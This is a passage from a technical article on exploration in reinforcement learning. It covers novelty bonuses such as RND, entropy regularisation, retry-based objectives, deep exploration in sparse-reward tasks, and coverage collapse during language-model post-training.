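where $n(s)$ is the number of visits to state $s$. With the square root, the bonus is 1 on the first visit, 0.1 on the hundredth and 0.01 on the ten-thousandth.

For larger problems, researchers often use a network's prediction error instead of a count, since networks tend to predict poorly on inputs unlike those they trained on. A natural design is to predict the next observation, but this goes wrong if part of the environment is random. For example, an agent watching television static can't learn to predict it, so the exploration bonus never fades. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem.

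Random network distillation, or RND, avoids this source of error. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, start with a network $f$ whose parameters are random and never change, and train a second network $\hat f$ to reproduce its output on the states that the agent visits. The bonus is the remaining error:

$$i_t = \lVert \hat f(s_t) - f(s_t) \rVert^2$$

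$f$ always gives the same output for the same input, so the second network can in principle learn to predict it exactly. To check that the error tracks novelty, Burda and colleagues trained the second network on images of handwritten digits, most of them zeros. The more examples of another digit the training set included, the lower the network's error on new images of that digit.

An RND bonus fades as the second network learns, but no formula determines how quickly. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) says this is because the bonus depends on the network's training dynamics rather than on a visit count. According to *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023), the second network can also generalise so well that the bonus vanishes. The agent may then stop exploring while parts of the environment are still unknown.

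### Bonuses for randomness

Policy-gradient methods such as PPO have no separate rule for exploring. They adjust the policy's parameters directly, raising the probability of actions that led to more reward than expected. The agent explores only while its policy gives several actions a reasonable probability, and training tends to concentrate probability on fewer actions. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) warns that without some form of regularisation, this loss of randomness is hard to control and can cause premature convergence.

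The standard countermeasure is an entropy bonus, which adds the policy's entropy to the objective:

$$J(\theta) + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_s\big[H(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s))\big], \qquad H(\pi(\cdot\mid s)) = -\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\ln \pi(a\mid s)$$

The coefficient $\beta$ sets how much randomness is worth relative to reward. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a large coefficient keeps the policy exploratory, while too small a coefficient may let it collapse early.

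For the bandit, the policy that maximises this objective plays B with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-0.1/\beta}}$$

If $\beta$ is 0.1, the best policy plays B 73% of the time and loses 0.027 coins per pull. If $\beta$ is 0.02, it plays B 99.3% of the time. Uncertainty doesn't appear in the formula, so a learner that knows both payout rates exactly behaves the same as one that has only estimated them.

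With a fixed coefficient $\beta$, exploration therefore never stops, so many researchers reduce $\beta$ during training. For example, the algorithm in *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shrinks the weight on entropy so that the objective gradually returns to the original one. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adjusts the coefficient during training because a fixed one doesn't respond to changes in the policy's entropy.

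Designers can also put the entropy into the reward itself. This approach is maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, and its objective is

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\big(r_t + \alpha H(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t))\big)\Big]$$

Here $\alpha$ plays the role of $\beta$, but the agent is also rewarded for reaching states where it can act randomly later. The best-known algorithm of this kind is soft actor-critic (SAC).

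### When exploration costs too much

Permanent randomness limits the return even if the agent's estimates are perfect. For example, suppose an ε-greedy agent that can move in four directions has to follow a 100-step path along the edge of a cliff. With ε = 0.1, each step carries a 2.5% chance of a random move over the edge, so the agent completes the path only about 8% of the time. If it learns the value of its own noisy behaviour, it may take a longer route inland, and it will still take that route if the randomness is removed at test time.

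Novelty can distract an agent from its task. Burda and colleagues trained agents for about two billion frames on hard Atari games, including Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player must cross many rooms and collect keys to score. On that game, a PPO agent without an exploration bonus reached a mean score of 2,497. The RND bonus raised the score to 8,152, above the human average of 4,753. An agent that instead received a bonus for errors in predicting the features of the next observation scored 400.

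The last agent ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. The version of the game that Burda and colleagues used sometimes repeats the player's previous action at random, so near a doorway the agent could not predict which room it would be in next. Its prediction error and bonus therefore stayed high. The RND agents also got distracted. Once they had collected the rewards they could reliably get, they often kept playing with dangerous objects, for example by jumping back and forth over a moving skull.

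An entropy bonus can do more lasting damage by changing which behaviour scores highest under the objective. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) gives a small example. At the start, the agent picks a number between −1 and 1. A negative number leads to a good state and any other number to a bad one. In the good state, the agent picks again and receives a reward of 1 if its number is between −0.1 and 0.1, and −20 otherwise. In the bad state, it receives −1 whatever it picks. The plan that earns the most reward is to go to the good state and then pick a number near 0.

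Maximum-entropy learning with $\alpha$ = 1 favours the bad state. An agent there can pick any number at no extra cost, and a uniform choice over an interval of length 2 has entropy $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. The good state leaves only an interval of length 0.2, whose entropy is $\ln 0.2 \approx -1.61$ (the entropy of a continuous choice can be negative). The values of the two states are therefore

$$V_{\text{good}} \approx 1 - 1.61 = -0.61, \qquad V_{\text{bad}} \approx -1 + 0.69 = -0.31$$

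With a discount factor of 0.99, these become −0.603 and −0.304 at the start. As expected, SAC's policy settled on numbers that lead to the bad state. PPO without an entropy bonus learned to go to the good state.

More data would not help SAC here, because it has already found the best policy for its maximum-entropy objective, and that policy does not earn the most reward. A smaller coefficient would help, since with these rewards SAC prefers the better policy once $\alpha$ falls below about 0.87. But Zhang and colleagues show that for any positive $\alpha$ there are rewards that cause the same problem. They also prove that adding suitable states to an environment can make the best maximum-entropy policy as bad as the worst possible policy, without changing the policy that maximizes reward.

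They then compared SAC and PPO on six control tasks. PPO did better on the three that need precise control under complex dynamics: steering a fast vehicle along a path, flying a four-rotor drone and walking with a four-legged robot. SAC did better on the other three, including Hopper (a simulated one-legged robot) and a task in which the agent must go around a wall to reach a goal. On that task, the PPO agent stayed in front of the wall as its policy lost its randomness.

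To see why SAC failed, Zhang and colleagues trained a second value estimate on the same data, but without entropy. In a state where the vehicle was about to leave its path, this estimate gave its highest values to actions that would steer it back. The estimate with entropy favoured an action that took it further away. SAC had therefore collected useful data and drawn the wrong conclusion from it. They next modified SAC to use the estimate without entropy in states where the two disagreed strongly. The results below are mean returns with standard deviations, and higher is better:

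| Version of SAC | Vehicle | Drone | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed α of 0.2 | −2,004 ± 868 | −475 ± 245 | 3,484 ± 324 |
| Automatically tuned α | −1,552 ± 637 | −667 ± 233 | 2,572 ± 901 |
| Entropy ignored where it misleads | −1,250 ± 725 | −248 ± 45 | 3,285 ± 958 |

The vehicle results vary too much between runs to be sure of a gain, but the drone's improvement is clearer. Automatic tuning helped on one task and hurt on the other two, perhaps because it applies the same coefficient in every state when only some states need precision. Zhang and colleagues present their modification as a test of the explanation because comparing the two estimates properly is impractical when actions have many dimensions.

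The benefit of an entropy bonus also depends on how many actions are optimal. In experiments reported in *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025), the bonus improved results with 10 or 15 optimal actions but not with fewer than five.

### Is the entropy coefficient a regularisation strength?

An agent with too much entropy scores badly in training, just as a supervised model underfits when its regularisation is too strong. Regularisation usually adds a penalty to the loss, for example on large parameters, so that the model fits the training examples less closely. An entropy bonus likewise adds a term to the objective and pulls the solution away from the one that scores best on the task itself.

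Bolland, Lambrechts and Ernst (2024), in *Behind the Myth of Exploration in Policy Gradients*, measured this pull in a simple environment. A car starts in one dip of a valley and gets more reward in a deeper dip on the other side of a hill. Its policy has just two parameters, one for how strongly it heads towards the deeper dip and one for how random its actions are. The return has two peaks, so a method that only ever climbs can get stuck on the lower one. Bolland and colleagues added a bonus either for randomness in the car's actions or for variety in the positions it visits:

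| Bonus | Weight | Return at the objective's highest peak | Return at a second peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 71.8 | 62.2 |
| Varied positions | 0.05 | 71.8 | 62.1 |
| Varied positions | 0.1 | 71.7 | No second peak |
| Varied positions | 1 | 68.6 | No second peak |
| Random actions | 0.01 | 71.4 | 61.9 |
| Random actions | 0.1 | 69.1 | 58.6 |
| Random actions | 0.5 | 64.1 | No second peak |

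The right bonus and weight remove the trap with almost no loss of return. Rewarding varied positions does this at a weight of 0.1. The ordinary entropy bonus on actions removes the trap only at a weight where the best remaining policy returns 64.1, barely more than the trap itself. Like regularisation strength, the weight can be too low or too high, and its best value depends on the problem.

In supervised learning, a penalty cannot lower the minimum training loss a model can reach. Researchers accept a higher training loss in the hope of a lower test loss. An entropy bonus, however, can raise the *training* return by helping the agent escape a poor solution.

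An entropy bonus also changes the data the agent learns from. Bolland and colleagues showed this with a corridor of 15 tiles in which the agent receives a reward only at the far end. The return has a single peak here, so there is no local optimum for the bonus to remove. But if the policy rarely goes towards the reward, all the sampled episodes may miss it. The estimated gradient is then zero, as though the policy were already optimal. Bolland and colleagues relate this to overfitting, since the policy looks optimal only on the states and actions that it samples often. An entropy bonus pushes the policy towards going both ways, which makes an update in the right direction more likely. A penalty on a classifier's parameters doesn't do this, because the classifier's training examples stay the same.

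An entropy bonus and a penalty on parameters also act on different things. *Wasserstein Proximal Policy Gradient* (2026) shows that the entropy weight is exactly the variance scale of Gaussian noise in the policy update. This noise acts on the distribution of actions, not on the network's parameters. In supervised learning, a penalty on overconfident predictions is therefore a closer counterpart than a penalty on parameters, because it also acts on the output probabilities.

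### Exploration from having several attempts

A recent line of work asks whether exploration needs a bonus at all. Nishimori, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of Exploration in Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning via Retrying*, start from the observation that exploring is useful only if the agent will get another chance. With a single attempt, the rational choice is whatever looks best now. Their objective, ReMax, scores a policy by the best of $M$ attempts, averaged over the learner's beliefs $\Pi$ about the payouts $\mu$:

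$$J^M(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\mu\sim\Pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{a_1,\dots,a_M\sim\pi}\Big[\max_{m}\,\mu_{a_m}\Big]$$

Suppose the learner knows that one of two machines pays 1 and the other nothing, and believes with 75% confidence that the right-hand machine is the one that pays. With one attempt, it should always choose the right-hand machine, for an expected result of 0.75. With two attempts, repeating the same choice gains nothing, and the best policy picks the right-hand machine 75% of the time, for an expected best result of 0.81. With three attempts, the best policy picks it 63% of the time, and the expected best result rises to 0.90.

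Unlike the entropy bonus, ReMax responds to uncertainty. Suppose one machine always pays 2, and the other has a 10% chance of paying 10 and otherwise pays nothing. With two attempts, the best ReMax policy chooses the risky machine about 31% of the time. If the risky machine instead has a 50% chance of paying 2, it can't beat the safe one, and the best policy never chooses it. An entropy bonus would give the risky machine the same probability in both cases, because its average payout is 1 in each.

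When the payouts are known, the best ReMax policy picks the best machine. *Retry Policy Gradients in Continuous Action Spaces* (2026) contrasts retrying, which leaves the optimal deterministic policy unchanged, with an entropy bonus, which generally changes the optimal policy. More attempts can still slow learning. If one machine pays 1 and the other 0, and the policy already picks the good one 90% of the time, the gradient towards it is a fifth as large with two attempts as with one.

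*Regret Analysis of Retry-Based Bandits* (Tong, Komiyama and colleagues, 2026) proved the first regret bounds for ReMax, for arms with normally distributed payouts. When ReMax uses two attempts and no two arms are equally good, its regret grows at the lowest possible logarithmic rate in the long run. With $M > 2$ attempts, the bound is $M-1$ times as high. In the paper's experiments, more attempts reduced the regret from underestimating the best arm, but did not always reduce total regret.

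Nishimori and colleagues also built ReMax into PPO. An agent in a game usually can't return to an earlier state, so their algorithm uses its own value estimates in place of real retries. It also allows a fractional number of attempts, $m$. On MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games, they tried values of $m$ from 0.9 to 3. Performance peaked at 1.2 to 1.4 and fell on both sides, so $m$ also has to suit the problem. At its best settings the method beat PPO with an entropy bonus, but they tuned $m$ and left the PPO baselines at default settings, which may account for some of the margin.

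On Craftax, a larger survival game, ReMax reached 11.87% of the maximum reward with $m$ = 1.2 but only 10.79% with $m$ = 1.4. PPO reached 9.31% without a bonus and 11.66% with an entropy bonus, so ReMax roughly matched a well-chosen entropy bonus. Nishimori and colleagues report that their game-playing agents explored mostly by varying their actions at random, as an entropy bonus encourages, and showed no clear sign of the planned information-gathering that the bandit version achieves. They suggest that a more explicit model of the agent's uncertainty might produce it.

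## How does too little exploration hold down performance in training?

An agent that never finds the rewarding behaviour has low returns in both training and testing, like an underfitted model. But the usual remedies for underfitting, a larger network and longer training, depend on the training data containing the pattern the model missed. If every recorded episode ended in failure, even a network that fits those episodes perfectly has had no example of success to learn from.

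Training longer on the same episodes does not help an agent that explores too little. Collecting more episodes gives it more chances to find the right behaviour by chance, but whether this helps depends on how unlikely that behaviour is. It can be unlikely from the start because the reward comes only after many correct actions in a row, or training can make it unlikely by moving the policy towards behaviour that is good but not the best.

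### A reward at the end of a chain

Suppose an episode has $N$ steps, and at each step one of two actions is correct. The agent receives a reward of 1 if it gets every step right and 0 otherwise. An agent that acts at random succeeds with probability $2^{-N}$, so it needs $2^N$ episodes on average for its first success. That is about a thousand episodes for 10 steps and a million for 20. For 50 steps it is about $10^{15}$, which would take a simulator running a million episodes per second about 36 years. Until the first success, every episode scores 0, so the agent has no evidence that any action is better than another.

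*Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (Osband, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) turns this chain into a small game. A diver starts in the top left corner of an $N \times N$ grid and at each step sinks one row and moves left or right. Only a diver who moves right every time reaches the chest in the bottom right corner, which holds either treasure (a reward of 1) or a bomb (−1). Each move right along this path gives a reward of $-0.01/N$. The agent assigns equal probability to treasure and bomb, and it isn't told which of its two actions moves the diver right, which varies from cell to cell.

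An agent that always follows its best estimate never reaches the chest. The chest is worth 0 on average, and getting there costs 0.01.

Adding random actions, as ε-greedy does, barely helps. Osband and colleagues call this approach dithering and estimate that it takes on the order of $2^N$ episodes to learn an $N$-step game. A small fixed ε can be much worse. With ε = 0.1, an agent that has learned what the buttons do moves right on only 5% of steps, because moving right is penalized and has never led to a reward. In a 10-step game it would reach the chest about once in $10^{13}$ episodes, compared with once in 1,024 for an agent that presses buttons at random.

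A bonus for new information also fails if it rewards only what the agent will learn from its next action. Once the agent knows what both buttons do in the first cell, pressing "right" there teaches it nothing new and still carries a small penalty, so the agent stops going right.

The game requires deep exploration, which Osband and colleagues define as exploration that takes into account how an action will affect later chances to learn. One way to explore deeply is to be optimistic. If the agent assumes the chest holds treasure until it has seen otherwise, it moves right wherever it knows how and guesses where it doesn't. Each episode teaches it the buttons in at least one new cell on the path, so it needs at most $N$ episodes, which for 50 steps is 50 instead of $10^{15}$.

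Thompson sampling can also be extended to whole episodes. Before each episode, the agent draws one plausible set of action values at random and acts on those values until the episode ends. Until the agent has opened the chest, half of these draws include treasure, and in those episodes it goes right all the way. It learns the best policy within about $2N$ episodes on average.

An agent that dithers randomises at every step rather than once per episode. A diver who must go right at all 50 steps to reach the bottom right corner will get there half the time by tossing one coin for the whole episode, but practically never by tossing a new coin at each step.

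For larger problems, Osband and colleagues approximate the random draw by fitting the value estimates to randomly perturbed copies of the data. They proved a regret bound of roughly $H\sqrt{SAHL}$ for the version that keeps a separate estimate for every state and action, where there are $S$ states, $A$ actions and $L$ episodes of $H$ steps. The bound therefore does not grow exponentially with the length of the chain. It applies to regret averaged over a particular distribution of environments, and it doesn't cover neural networks.

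### Montezuma's Revenge

The best-known example of a long chain is the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016) sorted Atari games by whether local exploration such as ε-greedy is enough to reach a high score. It classed Montezuma's Revenge as a hard game with sparse rewards.

The first reward is a key in the first room. To get it, the player has to climb down a ladder, jump onto a pole and then a platform, climb down again, avoid an enemy and climb another ladder, according to *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017). A deep Q-network (DQN), which uses a neural network to estimate the value of each action, scored 0 after 200 million frames with ε-greedy exploration. *Beating Atari with Natural Language Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2017) reports the same score for A3C, a policy-gradient algorithm, after a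 similar number of frames.

These zero scores are worse than chance. Random actions earn a reward about once in half a million steps, according to *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (2018). In the usual setting each action lasts four frames, so a random player would have found the key about 100 times in 200 million frames. The trained A3C agent tended to choose actions that killed it almost at once, which made it less likely to find the key than a random player.

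Training for far more episodes does eventually help, and Burda and colleagues' PPO agent scored points even without a bonus when given ten times as many frames. But most of the progress came from changing what the agent experienced. *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* started each episode from a chosen state in one recorded playthrough and otherwise used ordinary reinforcement learning. In the 50-step chain, an agent that starts one step from the end succeeds half the time. Once it has learned that step, it can start two steps from the end, and so on. At about two attempts per step, it learns the whole chain in roughly 100 episodes.

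*Go-Explore* (2019) achieved something similar without a demonstration. The algorithm stores the states it has reached, returns to one of them and explores from there, so it does not have to repeat the whole route by luck. A second phase turns the best routes into a policy that can cope with randomness in the game. It averaged 43,763 points without built-in knowledge of the game. An earlier algorithm with exploration bonuses had solved the first level in 10% of its runs.

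Too little exploration may not be the only thing holding down performance. In *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020), the agent DreamerV2 learned a model of the game and trained inside it. With no explicit exploration mechanism, it scored about as well as an agent with a curiosity bonus. The paper suggests that the model may have smoothed out the rare rewards or allowed more policy updates. If either is right, some agents occasionally find a reward but learn too little from it.

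### A controller stuck on the cheapest action

In a case that looks more like an ordinary engineering problem, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2025) trained agents to adjust a genetic algorithm while it ran, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration*. The algorithm searches for a hidden string of $n$ bits, and for each guess it learns only how many bits are right. In each round the agent chooses a number $\lambda$, and the algorithm tests about $2\lambda$ new guesses. The reward is the improvement in that round minus the number of guesses tested.

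A small $\lambda$ always takes less computation in the current round, but a larger one helps near the end of the search, when improvements are hard to find. Theorists derived a formula for the problem that sets $\lambda$ to about 1.4 when half the bits are right and to 10 when 99 out of 100 are.

The agents chose $\lambda = 1$, the smallest option, almost everywhere. For one of them, a double deep Q-network (DDQN, a more stable version of DQN), raising ε from 0.2 to as much as 0.5 made almost no difference. A PPO agent also got stuck, even when trained for 2 million steps instead of 500,000. An entropy bonus made its policy more varied, but performance then fluctuated without settling.

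Nguyen and colleagues had more success with a change to the reward. They subtracted a constant from every reward, which lowers the true value of every action. The network's initial estimates are then too high, and each action the agent tries drops in its estimate while the untried ones still look good. This is the same optimism that solves the diver's game. The table shows the average number of guesses the genetic algorithm needed, divided by $n$, under the best policy from each method:

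| Method | $n$ = 100 | $n$ = 300 |
|---|---|---|
| DDQN, original reward | 6.44 | 8.62 |
| DDQN, 3 subtracted from each reward | 5.42 | 6.48 |
| DDQN, 5 subtracted from each reward | 5.52 | 6.12 |
| DDQN, original reward, no discounting | 5.50 | 6.03 |
| Theorists' formula | 5.83 | 6.28 |
| Best known policy | 5.31 | 5.75 |

The same network did far better with the shifted reward, so its size was not the obstacle. Too little exploration was probably not the only obstacle. Removing the discount factor did about as well as shifting the reward, though learning was less steady. With a discount factor of 0.99, rewards more than about 100 steps away count for little, and a good run for $n$ = 100 takes about 150 steps. Subtracting a constant from the reward at every step also makes short runs score better, which favours a larger $\lambda$ even without extra exploration.

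### How training can make the best action rarer

In these examples the good behaviour was rare from the beginning. An agent can also start with a reasonable chance of taking the best action and become less likely to take it during training, even while its reward rises.

Most policies over a finite set of actions use the softmax function. Each action $a$ has a score $\theta_a$, and the policy chooses it with probability

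$$\pi(a) = \frac{e^{\theta_a}}{\sum_b e^{\theta_b}}$$

The expected reward is $J = \sum_b \pi(b)\, r(b)$. Raising $\theta_a$ makes $a$ more likely and every other action less likely. The derivatives are

$$\frac{\partial \pi(a)}{\partial \theta_a} = \pi(a)\big(1-\pi(a)\big), \qquad \frac{\partial \pi(b)}{\partial \theta_a} = -\pi(b)\,\pi(a) \;\text{ for } b \neq a$$

Multiplying each by its reward and adding them up gives

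$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta_a} = \pi(a)\,r(a) - \pi(a)\sum_b \pi(b)\,r(b) = \pi(a)\,\big(r(a) - J\big)$$

Here $r(a) - J$ is how much better the action is than the policy's average, and $\pi(a)$ scales the update by how often the policy takes the action. If the best action has probability 0.001, its update is only 0.001 times that difference. Supervised training with this action as the label would give a gradient of $1 - \pi(a)$, or 0.999.

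The factor $\pi(a)$ is there even if the learner knows every reward exactly, so it is a separate problem from partial feedback. In practice the two usually occur together, because a policy that rarely takes an action also rarely observes its reward.

A bandit with three arms shows what this can do. The arms pay 0, 0.9 and 1, and the policy currently chooses them with probabilities 0.2, 0.79 and 0.01. The expected reward is 0.79 × 0.9 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.721. The table shows the effect of one exact gradient step of size 0.1:

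| Reward of the arm | Probability before | Gradient | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2000 | −0.1442 | 0.1955 |
| 0.9 | 0.7900 | 0.1414 | 0.7946 |
| 1 | 0.0100 | 0.0028 | 0.0099 |

The expected reward rises to 0.725, but the best arm becomes slightly less likely. This happens because the probabilities have to add up to 1, and although the best arm's score goes up, the score of the arm with a reward of 0.9 goes up 50 times as much.

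The loss grows if training continues. With a step size of 1, the best arm's probability falls to about 0.05%, a twentieth of its starting value, and the expected reward is then almost exactly 0.9. The policy needs more than 10,000 further steps before it chooses the best arm half the time. Without the worthless arm, a policy that started with probability 0.01 on the best arm and 0.99 on the other would reach that point in about 540 steps. The best arm loses probability while the policy learns to avoid the worthless arm, because the policy does this mainly by shifting probability to the arm it already favours.

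*Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, in softmax bandits, a gradient step lowers the probability of the best arm whenever the second-best arm's probability is close enough to 1 and the policy meets a further condition.

*Fine-Tuning on Self-Generated and Reward-Weighted Data* (2026) proves that softmax bandit policies trained on their own reward-weighted choices eventually converge to the best arm, provided that every action starts with nonzero probability. It also finds that learning has two distinct time scales, and that data from a different policy can speed it up under certain conditions. The convergence guarantee is of little use to someone who can train for only a few thousand steps, who would see the reward flatten out at 0.9 and might conclude that the model could do no better.

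*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) describes the same difficulty in a language model that receives a reward of 1 for succeeding, 0 for an error and an intermediate amount for a fallback response. As the policy concentrates on any single outcome, the gradient shrinks in proportion to the probability left on the others. A model that falls back every time therefore gets almost no push towards trying to succeed. The result holds for language models that meet a mild condition on the gradients of their scores. In practice, the shrinking gradient made training very sensitive to the starting point and the size of the rewards.

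### Coverage collapse

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, asked how much too little exploration can hold down the performance of a policy that starts out well. They study a language model trained by reinforcement learning after it has learned from a large body of text. They treat each complete response $y$ to a prompt $x$ as a single action, so the problem is a contextual bandit. The starting policy is the base model, $\pi_{\text{base}}$.

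They measure the quality of a policy by its response coverage:

$$\mathcal{C}_\pi = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\frac{1}{\pi(Y^*_x \mid x)}\right]$$

Here $Y^*_x$ is the set of best responses to prompt $x$. For a single prompt, $\mathcal{C}_\pi$ is the average number of samples needed to get a best response, so a lower number means better coverage. A model that gives a best response one time in six has $\mathcal{C}_\pi = 6$. Sampling 26 responses from it and keeping the highest-scoring one would return a best response more than 99% of the time, without any training.

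Huang and colleagues then studied REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient algorithm from which PPO descends. It follows the gradient of the expected reward, optionally with a penalty for moving away from the base model:

$$J(\pi) - \frac{1}{\eta}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y)}\right]$$

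$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. The penalty is strong when $\eta$ is small and disappears when $\eta$ is infinite.

The theorem concerns a bandit that they constructed for the purpose. It has one prompt. The best response pays 1 and has a starting probability of 1/6. A second response pays $1 - 3\varepsilon$ and has a probability of 1/3. The remaining half of the probability is spread over about $1/\varepsilon$ worthless responses. Let $T$ be the step from which the policy stays within $\varepsilon$ of the maximum reward. For any $\varepsilon$ up to 1/64, any KL penalty and any step size $\alpha$ up to 1/5,

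$$T \ge \frac{e^{1/(4\sqrt{\varepsilon})}}{630\,\alpha\sqrt{\varepsilon}}$$

On the way there, the policy passes through a point where its coverage is worse than $\frac{1}{7}e^{1/(4\sqrt{\varepsilon})}$, although its expected reward has risen at every step until then. Huang and colleagues call this coverage collapse. It happens for the same reason as in the three-armed bandit, and the large number of worthless responses makes it worse. Each worthless response has so little probability that its score hardly moves, so training reduces their probability almost entirely by raising the score of the second-best response. This lowers the probability of the best response nearly as fast as that of the worthless ones.

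The exponential only matters for small $\varepsilon$. At the largest permitted step size, the proven minimum numbers of steps are:

| Permitted shortfall $\varepsilon$ | Any KL penalty | No penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 17 |
| 0.001 | 680 | $4 \times 10^{25}$ |
| 0.0001 | $6 \times 10^{10}$ | $10^{270}$ |

At $\varepsilon$ = 0.01 the bound is almost uninformative. Getting stuck also loses little reward in this bandit, since the second-best response's reward is only $3\varepsilon$ below the best. The theorem proves that good initial coverage does not guarantee fast learning, but it is less useful as an estimate of how long real training takes. Earlier lower bounds of this kind either grew with how rarely the initial policy took the best action or relied on extra difficulties such as sampling noise.

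Huang and colleagues widened the gap to make the example clearer. The best response has a reward of 1, the second-best has 0.8, and 100 others have 0. The best response starts with a probability of 1/16 and the second-best with 1/3. REINFORCE with a KL penalty first reached a reward of 0.99 at step 7,364, after a long plateau.

### Why a fixed penalty does not prevent it

A strong enough penalty for leaving the base model should protect the best response, because the base model gives that response often, but it also keeps the policy from improving. In the theorem's bandit, the policy can settle within $\varepsilon$ of the maximum only if the penalty strength $1/\eta$ is at most about $2.2\varepsilon$.

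With $\varepsilon$ = 0.01, the weight on the penalty is at most 0.022. If the best response has become 100 times rarer than in the base model, the penalty adds only $0.022 \times \ln 100 \approx 0.1$ to its effective reward, a tenth of the difference in reward between a good response and a worthless one. The gradient then multiplies this by the response's probability, which is now very small, so the pull back towards the base model becomes significant only after coverage has become exponentially worse.

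### Resetting the reference policy

The remedy that Huang and colleagues analyse is to measure the penalty from a recent policy instead of the base model. Training proceeds in stages. At the start of each stage the current policy becomes the new reference, and the learner then maximises reward with a strong penalty for moving away from it. If the learner solves each stage exactly, the policy after stage $t+1$ is

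$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_t(y \mid x)\, e^{\eta r(x,y)}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \pi_t(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{t \eta r(x,y)}$$

Each stage multiplies the weight of every response by a factor that depends only on its reward. The best response gets the largest factor, so its probability cannot fall. In the bandit with rewards of 1, 0.8 and 0, and the $\eta$ of 0.78 that Huang and colleagues used, the formula gives:

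| Stages completed | Probability of the best response | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6% | 0.33 |
| 1 | 10% | 0.47 |
| 5 | 27% | 0.81 |
| 10 | 47% | 0.89 |
| 30 | 95% | 0.99 |

The earlier run with a fixed penalty used an $\eta$ of 23.6, about the total of 30 stages of 0.78, so both methods were converging to almost the same final policy. But only gradient ascent on the weakly penalised objective passes through a policy that almost never gives the best response.

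Training reached a reward of 0.99 at step 2,911 with the reference reset every 100 steps, and at step 520 with a reset every 10 steps. More frequent resets are not always better, because the gradient of the KL divergence is zero at the reference itself. Resetting after every step would cancel the penalty and leave plain REINFORCE. Huang and colleagues note that common practice is to take only one to four gradient steps per stage, but their theory suggests taking enough to solve each stage fairly accurately.

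They prove that even if the learner solves each stage only approximately, the shortfall after $T$ stages is at most $\ln(2\,\mathcal{C}_{\text{base}})/(\eta T)$, provided the errors are small enough. For most prompts, every policy along the way gives a best response at least half as often as the base model does. They also prove that several practical algorithms, including a simplified PPO with resets, can keep the errors that small. The number of gradient steps this version of PPO needs grows as $\mathcal{C}_{\text{base}}/\varepsilon^3$, up to logarithmic factors and a constant for the scale of the problem, rather than exponentially.

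These guarantees require stronger assumptions than the negative result. The policy has to be a softmax over a linear function of fixed features, as if training adjusted only the last layer of a network, and the reward must be linear in the same features. In a real language model all the layers change, and training on one response alters the probabilities of many others, which could either protect the best response or make the policy lose it sooner. The negative result is also limited, because it uses exact gradients on a hand-built bandit with a separate score for every response. Huang and colleagues expect collapse to persist in messier conditions but do not test this on a language model.

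Training recipes differ in how they handle the KL penalty. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, was trained with periodic resets of the reference model. ProRL, a method for long training runs, also used resets, after its developers found that a penalty tied to a fixed reference could dominate the loss and slow the updates. Other recipes, such as DAPO and Open-Reasoner-Zero, leave out the penalty. Their success suggests that collapse is not inevitable without one, although these models may still have lost some of their best responses.

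## How does a policy become overfitted to its own experience?

An agent can also explore too little after it has found good behaviour. Its training return is then high, perhaps the highest possible, but it collects data only about the narrow set of states on the route it repeats. If an agent in a predictable environment takes its preferred action with probability 0.99 at each of 10 steps, about 90% of its episodes are identical.

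Many features that occur together along one route do not occur together elsewhere. A commuter who catches the same train from platform 4 every morning can find it without reading the departure board, until the day it leaves from platform 6. If a neural network were trained on the mornings before the change, the data would not favor the destination over the platform number, since both would predict the right train equally well.

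### The Frozen T-Maze

Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023), in *Bad Habits*, built a small maze in which this happens. The agent starts at the left-hand end, where it sees a green or purple signal. It has to walk to the right-hand end and enter the goal of the same colour. The correct goal gives a reward of 1, the wrong one −1, and each step −0.1, so the agent should take a direct path. It sees its location at every step but the signal only at the start. The agent can remember the signal because its network receives a stack of past observations.

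Suppose the agent settles on an upper path when the signal is green and a lower path when it is purple. After the first move, its location reveals which signal it received, so it can forget the signal, head for the goal at the end of its path and be right every time. This works only if the two paths don't overlap, since a shared cell would give no clue to the colour.

The benefit of remembering the signal disappears as the policy settles. Let $q$ be the probability that the agent is on the path that matches its signal. An agent that goes by location alone enters the wrong goal with probability $1-q$ and gets −1 instead of 1, so forgetting the signal lowers its return by about $2(1-q)$ per episode. The loss is 1 point if the agent picks its path at random, 0.02 points if $q$ is 0.99, and nothing if $q$ is 1. Episodes in which relying on location fails also become rare. With $q$ at 0.99, a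 batch of 15 episodes has an 86% chance of containing none.

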